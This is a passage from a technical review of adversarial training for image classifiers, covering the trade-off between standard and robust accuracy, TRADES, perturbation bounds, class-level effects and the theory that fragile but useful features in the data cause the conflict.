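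Separate layers in effect produce two networks with the same filters. With the clean layers, Xie and Yuille's network classified 79.3% of unaltered images correctly, slightly more than the 78.9% of an ordinary network. With the adversarial layers, which provide the robustness, it classified 64.4% correctly. Each test image requires a choice between the two sets of layers, but *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that it is unknown whether a test image is clean or adversarial. The method in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids the choice by separating the layers only during training and using the adversarial ones for every test image.

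The fair comparison is therefore between networks that treat all test images alike. Training on adversarial images alone gave 62.3% standard accuracy. When the adversarial layers were used for all test images, adding clean images to training raised standard accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9. Xie and Yuille got a better result with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so cannot mix statistics from clean and adversarial images. That network reached 67.5% standard and 39.0% robust accuracy, a gain of 5.2 points in standard accuracy over adversarial-only training with almost no loss of robust accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the change of normalisation rather than from the clean images, and standard accuracy is still 11.4 points below the ordinary network's.

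Batch normalisation probably doesn't explain the results of Tsipras and colleagues. Xie and Yuille found that mixed training with shared layers produced models that were robust to strong attacks on ImageNet at a bound of 8/255, and they cite similar findings on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They suggest that clean and adversarial images differ less when the bound is small or the dataset is simple.

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes a network that normalised clean and adversarial images with the same statistics but learned a separate scale and shift for each. It performed about as well as networks with fully separate normalisation layers. The network therefore needed a few trainable parameters for each kind of image, but not separate statistics.

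Xie and Yuille tested how much those few parameters can do by taking the network trained only on adversarial images and retraining just its normalisation layers on clean ones. Standard accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to the ordinary network. When they instead retrained an ordinary network's normalisation layers on adversarial images, its robust accuracy was 0%. Filters learned from adversarial images evidently work quite well for clean images too, although the 73% doesn't measure how the first network would perform under attack after retraining.

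### Adversarial examples that raise standard accuracy

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used separate normalisation to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Its method, AdvProp, gives the clean and adversarial losses equal weight and sends the adversarial images through auxiliary normalisation layers, which it discards after training.

On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then a leading large network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, from 76.7% to 77.1%. The same mixed training with shared layers lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 73.5%. Separate layers mattered less for large EfficientNets, and EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% even with shared layers. The perturbations were small, mostly between 1/255 and 4/255, and the smallest network did best at 1/255.

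So training on adversarial examples need not lower standard accuracy. But AdvProp doesn't remove the trade-off, because the network kept after training uses the clean layers, and Xie and colleagues were not trying to build a defence. When they ran unaltered images through the auxiliary layers of EfficientNet-B7 instead, accuracy was 83.3%, lower than with ordinary training.

### TRADES

The mixed objective compares the model's output with the true label twice, once for the clean image and once for the attacked one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a different pairing, which they named TRADES. It starts from an exact identity:

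robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus standard accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly when unaltered but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary.

Splitting the error in this way gives a different view of the half-clean batches used by Tsipras and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding clean images lowered natural error from 20.4% to 15.3% but raised boundary error from 37.6% to 47.2%. The model classified more unperturbed images correctly, but attacks turned correct predictions into wrong ones on a larger share of all images.

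Zhang and colleagues constructed an extreme case of this trade-off. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50%. The example proves that the two goals can conflict, but it relies on the true class changing within ε, which a sensible perturbation bound is supposed to prevent.

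Neither natural error nor boundary error can serve directly as a training loss, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the prediction. An attacked image x′ gets a different prediction from the original when f(x) · f(x′) is negative. Zhang and colleagues used a loss φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative. With the worst permitted x′ chosen for each image, the average of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ) is at least the boundary error for any positive λ. They similarly replaced natural error with an ordinary loss on the true label. They proved that the resulting upper bound on robust error is the tightest that holds for every classifier and every data distribution.

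For many classes the objective becomes

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is now the list of class probabilities, the maximum runs over all permitted x′, and β = 1/λ. The first part is the clean loss. The second is a consistency term, which compares the model's two outputs with each other and leaves out the label. In practice it is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in *SORA* (2026). This is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of class k for the clean and the attacked image, and it equals zero when the two outputs agree.

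Three invented cases with two classes show how this differs from an adversarial loss against the true label.

| Probability of correct class, clean | Probability of correct class, attacked | Adversarial loss | Consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.409 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0 |

The adversarial loss is the same in the top two rows because it depends only on the attacked output. The consistency term is large where the attack changed the output a lot and almost zero where the model was already unsure about the clean image. TRADES therefore puts little pressure on the model to become confident about an attacked image when it is unsure about the clean one.

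In the last row the model is wrong both times, and the consistency term is zero. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes this as a weakness of TRADES, which pulls the two outputs together whether or not the clean prediction is right. For this reason, a later method, MART, treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently.

The clean loss is also necessary in TRADES, unlike in ordinary PGD training, where the adversarial loss still rewards correct answers when α = 0. A model that gives every image the same output would minimize the consistency term on its own. Zhang and colleagues note that in the example with the strips, the classifier that minimizes their objective approaches such a model as β grows. However, the consistency term needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images.

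The PGD attack now searches for the permitted image whose output differs most from the output for the original image. The divergence between the two outputs and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the search starts from a tiny random shift.

Raising β moves a network along its trade-off curve, much as lowering α does. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.031, just under 8/255, and tested it with 20-step PGD.

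| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered standard accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered standard accuracy by another 5.3. On MNIST, with a bound of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

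In 2019, the TRADES results looked like a large advance. With β = 6 and the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' wide network, TRADES reached 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% and 47.04%, and Zhang and colleagues' implementation of Kurakin and colleagues' mixed objective reached 85.25% and 45.89%. With β = 1, TRADES beat both methods on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%.

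### How the weightings compare in 2026

Settings have changed little since then. *SORA* uses β = 6, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses β = 5. Others leave out the clean loss. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) defines standard adversarial training by the min-max objective and still lists the drop in standard accuracy among the method's longstanding problems.

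TRADES has mostly lost its advantage in newer tests. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same CIFAR-10 network three times with each objective, using a perturbation bound of 8/255 and the same schedule.

| Training | Standard accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0 | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
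| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |

With β = 6, TRADES is 1.2 points ahead in standard accuracy and 0.4 points ahead under AutoAttack, but behind under PGD. These differences are small, given that standard accuracy typically varied by half a point or more between runs of the same method. Ye and colleagues also kept the version of each run's network that did best under PGD on the test images, which makes all the figures somewhat too favourable.

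Much of the gap in 2019 probably came from how the networks were trained rather than from the objective. Ye and colleagues also ran PGD training with α = 0 on a network the same size as the one Mądry and colleagues used. The new network reached 51.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the original, and its standard accuracy was only about 1.6 points lower.

They also tried a negative weight on the clean loss in their own method, ExGrad, which updates the network with a weighted sum of three gradients: one from the clean loss, one from the adversarial loss, and one from the adversarial loss after a small harmful change to the network's parameters. The weights add up to one, but any of them can be negative.

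When Ye and colleagues fixed the clean weight at 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, standard accuracy fell from 84.91% to 83.27%, 81.81% and 81.17%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 55.53% to 56.44%, 57.12% and 57.40%. Lowering the weight below zero therefore still traded standard accuracy for robustness, at least as measured by PGD. In the runs where the method chose its own weights, letting it subtract more of the clean gradient raised PGD accuracy from 56.51% to 59.23% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 51.25% to 49.96%.

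## What a fixed bound costs in practice

Changing the weight on the clean loss moves a network along its trade-off curve, but no weighting that keeps the network robust has restored the accuracy of ordinary training. Papers on robust models seldom report the size of this accuracy loss because they usually compare a new model with earlier robust models rather than with an ordinary network. In July 2026 Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 robust models on RobustBench.

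### The gap to ordinary networks

For each robust model, Bunzel looked for the published standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, and found it for 90 models. For another 94, no such figure had been published, so Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers instead of 40 and is twice as wide. Two models had no match.

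| Data and bound | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean gap, exact and proxy matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

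The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet needed none. They matter more on CIFAR-100, partly because of an apparent mistake. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model at 75.13% standard accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies the proxy's accuracy is 95.34%, which is exactly its accuracy on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, a similar network, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high. The 14.0-point average from exact matches is safer, although it comes from only ten models.

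The comparison also understates the gaps in other ways. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were trained with extra data, while the published figures for ordinary WideResNets come from the standard training set. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with their original recipes, although better recipes now exist for some of them.

The RobustBench averages also include many variants of the standard method, and even a model that mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one. In controlled experiments by Mądry and colleagues and by Tsipras and colleagues, PGD training itself lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 13 points at 8/255, so the leaderboard's average is at the low end of that range.

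The gap varies widely between models. Among the exact matches on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it ranges from 2.2 to 15.8 points. On the other lists, a few robust models beat their match, by at most 0.4 points. The gap is larger when the choice of architecture is unrestricted. The best ordinary models are then ahead of the robust ones by an average of 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet.

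Standard accuracy drops less with the Euclidean bound of 0.5, and the different models on that list are not the only reason. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, trained the same 18-layer network with PGD under both norms. On CIFAR-10, its standard accuracy was 82.92% with the maximum-norm bound of 8/255 and 87.76% with the Euclidean bound. The figures were 56.56% and 65.00% on CIFAR-100, and 46.32% and 59.36% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. How much accuracy the network loses therefore depends heavily on which perturbations it has to resist.

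### How the loss grows with the training bound

Tsipras and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 using only PGD examples, with perturbation bounds up to 8/255. Each time the bound doubled, the drop in standard accuracy roughly doubled.

*SORA* extends the range to 16/255, with two faster methods that attack in a single step. N-FGSM adds a lot of random noise to the image before the step and does not project the result back within the bound. The other method, also called SORA, uses recent gradients to estimate how far the attack can usefully move. The PGD figures below appear to use the same bound for testing as for training.

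| Training bound | N-FGSM, standard accuracy | N-FGSM, PGD | SORA, standard accuracy | SORA, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | 87.85% | 66.86% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 79.90% | 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 72.18% | 37.32% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 67.66% | 27.12% |

With N-FGSM, each 4/255 increase in the perturbation bound lowers standard accuracy by 8 to 10 points. SORA loses less standard accuracy at 16/255, but is also slightly less robust at that bound.

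A third method, MultiGrad, is an apparent exception to the pattern, with standard accuracy rising from 73.50% at 12/255 to 74.87% at 16/255. But its accuracy under PGD at 16/255 is 0.00%, because training had run into catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which a network stays resistant to one-step attacks but loses all resistance to stronger ones. High standard accuracy at a large training bound may therefore be a sign that the network is not robust.

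These experiments raised the training and test bounds together. Two others kept the test bound at 8/255 and made only the training attack stronger, to measure how much this helps at that bound.

The first is a set of SORA runs on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the step. SORA draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and a maximum, and on CIFAR-10 it nearly always uses the largest maximum allowed. Average steps of about 6/255, 8/255 and 10/255 gave standard accuracies of 83.97%, 79.84% and 75.87%, and accuracies under PGD of 45.70%, 48.70% and 49.36%. The first increase in step size lowered standard accuracy by 4.1 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 3.0. The second lowered standard accuracy by another 4.0 points and raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.7.

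Wang and Liu report a similar result for ReBAT, a 2023 method that treats training as a game between the network and the attacker and tries to keep the two in balance. ReBAT has an option to use a larger bound, such as 10/255, after the first reduction in the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the best checkpoint's standard accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 50.91%. The tradeoff was a little better at the end of training, when standard accuracy fell by 3.2 points and robustness rose by 0.4. Wang and Liu also tried the larger bound with their own method, where standard accuracy fell by 3.4 points and robustness rose by 0.25, and they advised against using it.

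Neither experiment tested the networks at 10/255, where the larger training bound might have helped more. But robustness at 8/255 barely improved further, while standard accuracy kept falling. If the same holds for individual images, a bound that is too large for some of them reduces accuracy and adds little robustness, which is part of the reasoning behind per-example bounds.

### Protection at other bounds

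An attacker has no reason to stay within the bound used in training. Kurakin and colleagues claimed, without giving figures, that training with a fixed ε protects only at that value. The claim sounds odd because the box of images permitted at a smaller ε lies inside the box permitted at a larger one. A network that resists every perturbation up to 8/255 must also resist every perturbation up to 3/255, so true robust accuracy can never rise as ε grows.

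This is because Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with one-step attacks. *SORA* includes an extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network trained with the fast gradient sign method. The table compares it with networks trained by ten-step PGD and by TRADES, all with the usual training bound of 8/255.

| Test bound | One-step training, one-step attack | PGD training, PGD attack | TRADES, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
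| 3/255 | 38.17% | 70.50% | 69.05% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 63.10% | 61.16% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 45.94% | 45.87% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 30.32% | 32.59% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 16.96% | 20.05% |

The one-step network does far better at 5/255 than at 3/255, but PGD reduces its accuracy to below 0.2% at every bound in the table. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting. When every training perturbation has the same large size and nearly the same direction, the network can lower its loss only near the points where those perturbations land and leave it high elsewhere in the box. PGD searches the box in several steps and can find places where the loss is still high, so training on PGD perturbations removes most of them.

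Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks at a range of bounds and found that accuracy at every bound below the training ε was equal to or better than accuracy at the training ε. Above the training ε, accuracy declined gradually on CIFAR-10, as the table shows, but on MNIST it dropped sharply just past the training bound of 0.3. The sharp drop is unsurprising, because the MNIST network's threshold filters block only perturbations below a certain size.

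Accuracy can also drop steeply on images that are less black-and-white. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey-scale pictures of clothing, using 20-step PGD and weighting the clean and adversarial losses equally. The network trained at a bound of 0.1 kept 72.98% accuracy under attack at 0.1, but only 8.35% at 0.2. Raising the attack bound from 9/255 to 17/255 reduced the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 45.94% to 16.96%.

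The choice of test bound also decides whether TRADES or PGD training looks better. As the TRADES column shows, TRADES trails PGD training by 1.5 points at 3/255 and leads it by 3.1 at 17/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that such reversals are common. When they moved the test bound away from RobustBench's, 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places under the Euclidean norm, and all ten ImageNet models changed by at least two under the maximum norm. They propose measuring the whole curve of accuracy against ε. Their attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. These perturbations give the robust accuracy at every ε at once, as the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε.

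### Random training bounds

Kurakin and colleagues got their best results by drawing the random bounds from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 8/255, ignoring the sign and cutting the distribution off at 16/255. This made bounds near zero about seven times as likely as bounds near the maximum. The resulting ImageNet network had almost the same accuracy, between 73.5% and 74.5%, against one-step attacks at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

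Training with random bounds evened out the network's protection against one-step attacks but left it vulnerable to multi-step ones. The size of the training perturbations varied, but each perturbation was still a single step in one direction.

*SORA* tested a newer form of the idea on PathMNIST, a collection of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Removing the random draw of step sizes lowered accuracy under PGD only slightly, from 45.56% to 45.35%. Keeping the random draw but removing the rule that adapts the maximum step to the network lowered it to 17.23%. On that dataset, choosing a suitable size mattered much more than varying it at random. All these results are for one-step training. Random bounds are less useful in PGD training because it doesn't show the extreme overfitting to one ε that they were meant to prevent.

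### Robustness under a different norm

A network trained with a maximum-norm bound may also gain some robustness to Euclidean attacks, because the two permitted regions overlap. The overlap depends on the number of pixel values. An MNIST image has 784, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes that a maximum-norm bound of ε allows Euclidean changes as large as √784 × ε, or 28ε. With the usual ε of 0.3, this limit is 8.4, which is reached only if every pixel changes by the full 0.3.

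Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under Euclidean attacks even at a bound of 4.5, where the perturbations were large enough to confuse a person. That bound lets an attacker turn 20 pixels from fully black to fully white, which is far outside the box used in training. Mądry and colleagues searched for such changes with PGD, but the network's threshold filters mask the gradient for dark pixels, so PGD may well have missed perturbations that another attack would find.

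Sparse attacks differ even more from the training conditions. They change only a few pixel values, but can change each by any amount. The ℓ₀ norm counts the altered values, and the ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of the changes. A network trained with a bound of 8/255 on every pixel value never trains on an image in which one value has changed from 0 to 255. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model robust to small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against sparse ones, and point out that existing leaderboards don't test for this.

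### Which classes lose the most

The loss of standard accuracy varies widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with PGD adversarial training at 8/255. The table lists the two classes with the lowest accuracy and the two with the highest after ordinary training.

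| Class | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, PGD training | Loss | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 points | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 points | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 points | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 points | 65.7% |

Adversarial training reduces standard accuracy on cats more than five times as much as on cars, and leaves cats with about a quarter of the robustness of cars, although CIFAR-10 has the same number of images of each. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a larger network, on SVHN, and with Euclidean bounds.

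One might object that adversarial training simply multiplies the errors a network already makes. Error on cats roughly tripled, from 11.3% to 34.8%, and error on cars more than tripled, from 1.8% to 6.1%, so in relative terms cats fared no worse than cars. Xu and colleagues considered a similar objection, that the gaps might be only a by-product of lower average accuracy, and answered it with a model in which average accuracy barely changes.

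The model has two equally common classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The clouds' centres are the same distance from zero in opposite directions, and one cloud is more spread out, which makes its class harder to classify. An attacker with bound ε moves every point towards the other class by ε in each coordinate, so the most robust linear classifier is the one that would be most accurate if both centres were ε closer to zero in each coordinate. As ε grows, the centres move together and the best boundary shifts towards the harder class.

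As an example with one input, let the harder class be centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the easier class at −2 with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Boundary | Error on harder class | Error on easier class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | −0.34 | 12.1% | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| Most robust classifier, ε = 0.5 | −0.08 | 14.9% | 2.8% | 8.8% |

On unaltered data, the average error rises by only 0.3 points, but the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 points to 12.1. Robust training can thus make the classes more unequal without lowering overall accuracy much. In the model, however, the easier class gains accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 even ships and cars lost some.

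*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that some classes lost more accuracy than others with every dataset, architecture, optimiser and training schedule tested, partly because some classes have similar features and are easily confused. For cats and dogs, this is a more plausible explanation than a difference in spread. In the paper's experiments, giving the weaker classes more weight in the training loss narrowed the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

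Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a way to measure class differences without running an attack, and it cites later remedies that reweight the classes or give each class its own attack strength.

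## The view that the conflict lies in the data

Neither the clean-loss term nor any choice of training bound has given a robust network the standard accuracy of an ordinary one. Tsipras and colleagues proposed that the lost accuracy comes from the data and from ε. Some of the patterns that make a classifier accurate are so faint that an attacker can reverse them within the perturbation bound. A robust classifier has to ignore these patterns, so it makes more mistakes. On this view, no change to training could recover the lost accuracy, even with unlimited training images and perfect optimisation.

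### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial dataset to prove that this can happen. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 inputs, or features. The first feature equals y with probability p (0.95 in their example) and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

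Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, so a classifier has to use the weak ones to do much better.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η. The strong feature can fall from 1 to 0.94, but its sign stays the same. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average of the weak features points to the wrong class 99.87% of the time. Each change is small compared with the feature's random variation, but all 10,000 shift the average in the same direction.

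### The limit on robust accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the conflict by combining the two kinds of feature. If ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

The proof uses the attacker just described, who subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. After the attack, the weak features of class +1 have exactly the distribution that those of class −1 had before it, and vice versa. An attacked example with label +1 and a correct strong feature therefore has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. An unaltered example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature looks exactly the same. Any answer a classifier gives for such inputs is right for one group and wrong for the other.

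Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its standard error is

p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂ ≤ δ.

An attacked example whose strong feature is right looks like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier gets it right with probability e₂. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples with a wrong strong feature right with probability e₁. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

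p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁.

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives p·e₂ + p²/(1 − p)·e₁. This is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, because p²/(1 − p) ≥ 1 − p whenever p is at least one half. The standard error is at most δ, so the accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9.5% |
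| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The 99% row can also be worked out directly. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and the classifier may misclassify at most 1% of all examples, so it must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right. It is then wrong on at least four-fifths of the attacked examples that look like those. These attacked examples make up 95% of the total, so the ones it gets right are at most a fifth of 95%, or 19% of the total. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the values in the last row, so the limit in that row cannot be tightened.

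The proof doesn't depend on the training method, the architecture or the amount of data. The limit applies even to the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible when the distribution is known exactly.

A second theorem in the same paper describes the effect of training on this dataset for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a wide margin. With η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, ordinary training gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, and both accuracies equal p, so standard accuracy falls even though the method works perfectly.

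### What this implies for the bound

The conflict depends on how large ε is relative to η. The table shows the two simple classifiers from the example with η = 0.03.

| ε | Average of weak features, accuracy under attack | Strong feature, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At ε = 0.01, averaging the weak features is better on both measures. At ε = 0.02, it is already worse under attack, even though this is well below the 0.06 that the theorem requires. A smaller bound would avoid most of the conflict, but the classifier would be safe only against smaller attacks.

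Per-example bounds are meant to be smaller for images that can tolerate less change, but the signal η in this dataset is also the same for every example, so a bound that is too large for one is too large for all. Giving a smaller training bound to the 5% of examples whose strong feature is wrong might still raise standard accuracy, but the theorem limits every classifier however it was trained, so robust accuracy under the full ε would have to fall accordingly.

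This argument against per-example bounds depends on η being the same for every example. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a model in which η is below ε for hard examples and above it for the rest. In this model, adding hard examples to adversarial training raises standard accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. It lowers both on the other test examples. If photographs differ in the same way, a per-example bound could account for the difference.

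### Looking for the pattern in real data

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real images behave this way by training linear classifiers to tell MNIST 5s from 7s, with ε = 0.2. They measured how strongly each pixel correlates with the label. As a rough rule, a pixel is worth using in a linear classifier under attack only if this correlation is at least ε. The ordinary classifier had weight even on very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one had none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. They also used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and found that extending this set to weaker pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness.

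That matches the theory closely, but a linear classifier can only weight the raw pixels. A deep network can combine many weak pixels into a feature that is harder to reverse, such as the threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained deep networks on different amounts of data. With few images, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the standard accuracy of the robust networks fell below that of ordinary ones. If a shortage of data were the only cause of the loss, the gap should shrink as the training set grows.

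### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for fragile patterns in photographs. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average remains positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image, that is, if

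E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0,

where the minimum runs over all permitted δ. A useful feature whose average the attacker can make negative is non-robust. A weak feature in the artificial dataset has an average of η without an attack and η − ε with one, so it is non-robust once ε exceeds η.

In their most striking experiment, they trained a new network on images that all seem to have the wrong label. They made these images by altering each CIFAR-10 training image, within a Euclidean bound of 0.5, to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assign it to a chosen wrong class, and then labelling it as that class. In one version the wrong class was always the next one in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". They tested the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

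A network that had learned what a cat looks like from this training set would call every cat in the test set a deer, and would get almost every image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, the corresponding figures were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

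Other networks can learn these patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on the images labelled with the next class. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. This suggests that adversarial examples often work on networks other than the one they were made for because separate networks learn the same fragile features, which the data contain.

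Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They took each CIFAR-10 image as a target and altered an unrelated training image until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the target. They gave the altered image the target's label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way using an ordinary network. All the bounds in the table are Euclidean.

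| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the first rebuilt dataset, without any attacks, produced considerable robustness, so vulnerability depends at least partly on the data. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much fragile features contribute to accuracy. Standard accuracy fell by 9.9 points with that dataset, but it also fell by 7.6 points with the control, which was meant to keep the ordinary network's features, so most of the drop probably comes from how the images were made.

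Other researchers soon questioned how far these results go. Gabriel Goh showed that with randomly chosen labels, the perturbations can leave traces of robust features, which would account for some of the 63.3%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but pointed to the version in which every cat is labelled "deer". There the robust features point to the wrong class, so they can only lower accuracy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. These exploit flaws in one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this too, saying they had meant only that useful fragile features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, so repairing every flaw in the model would still leave some of it.

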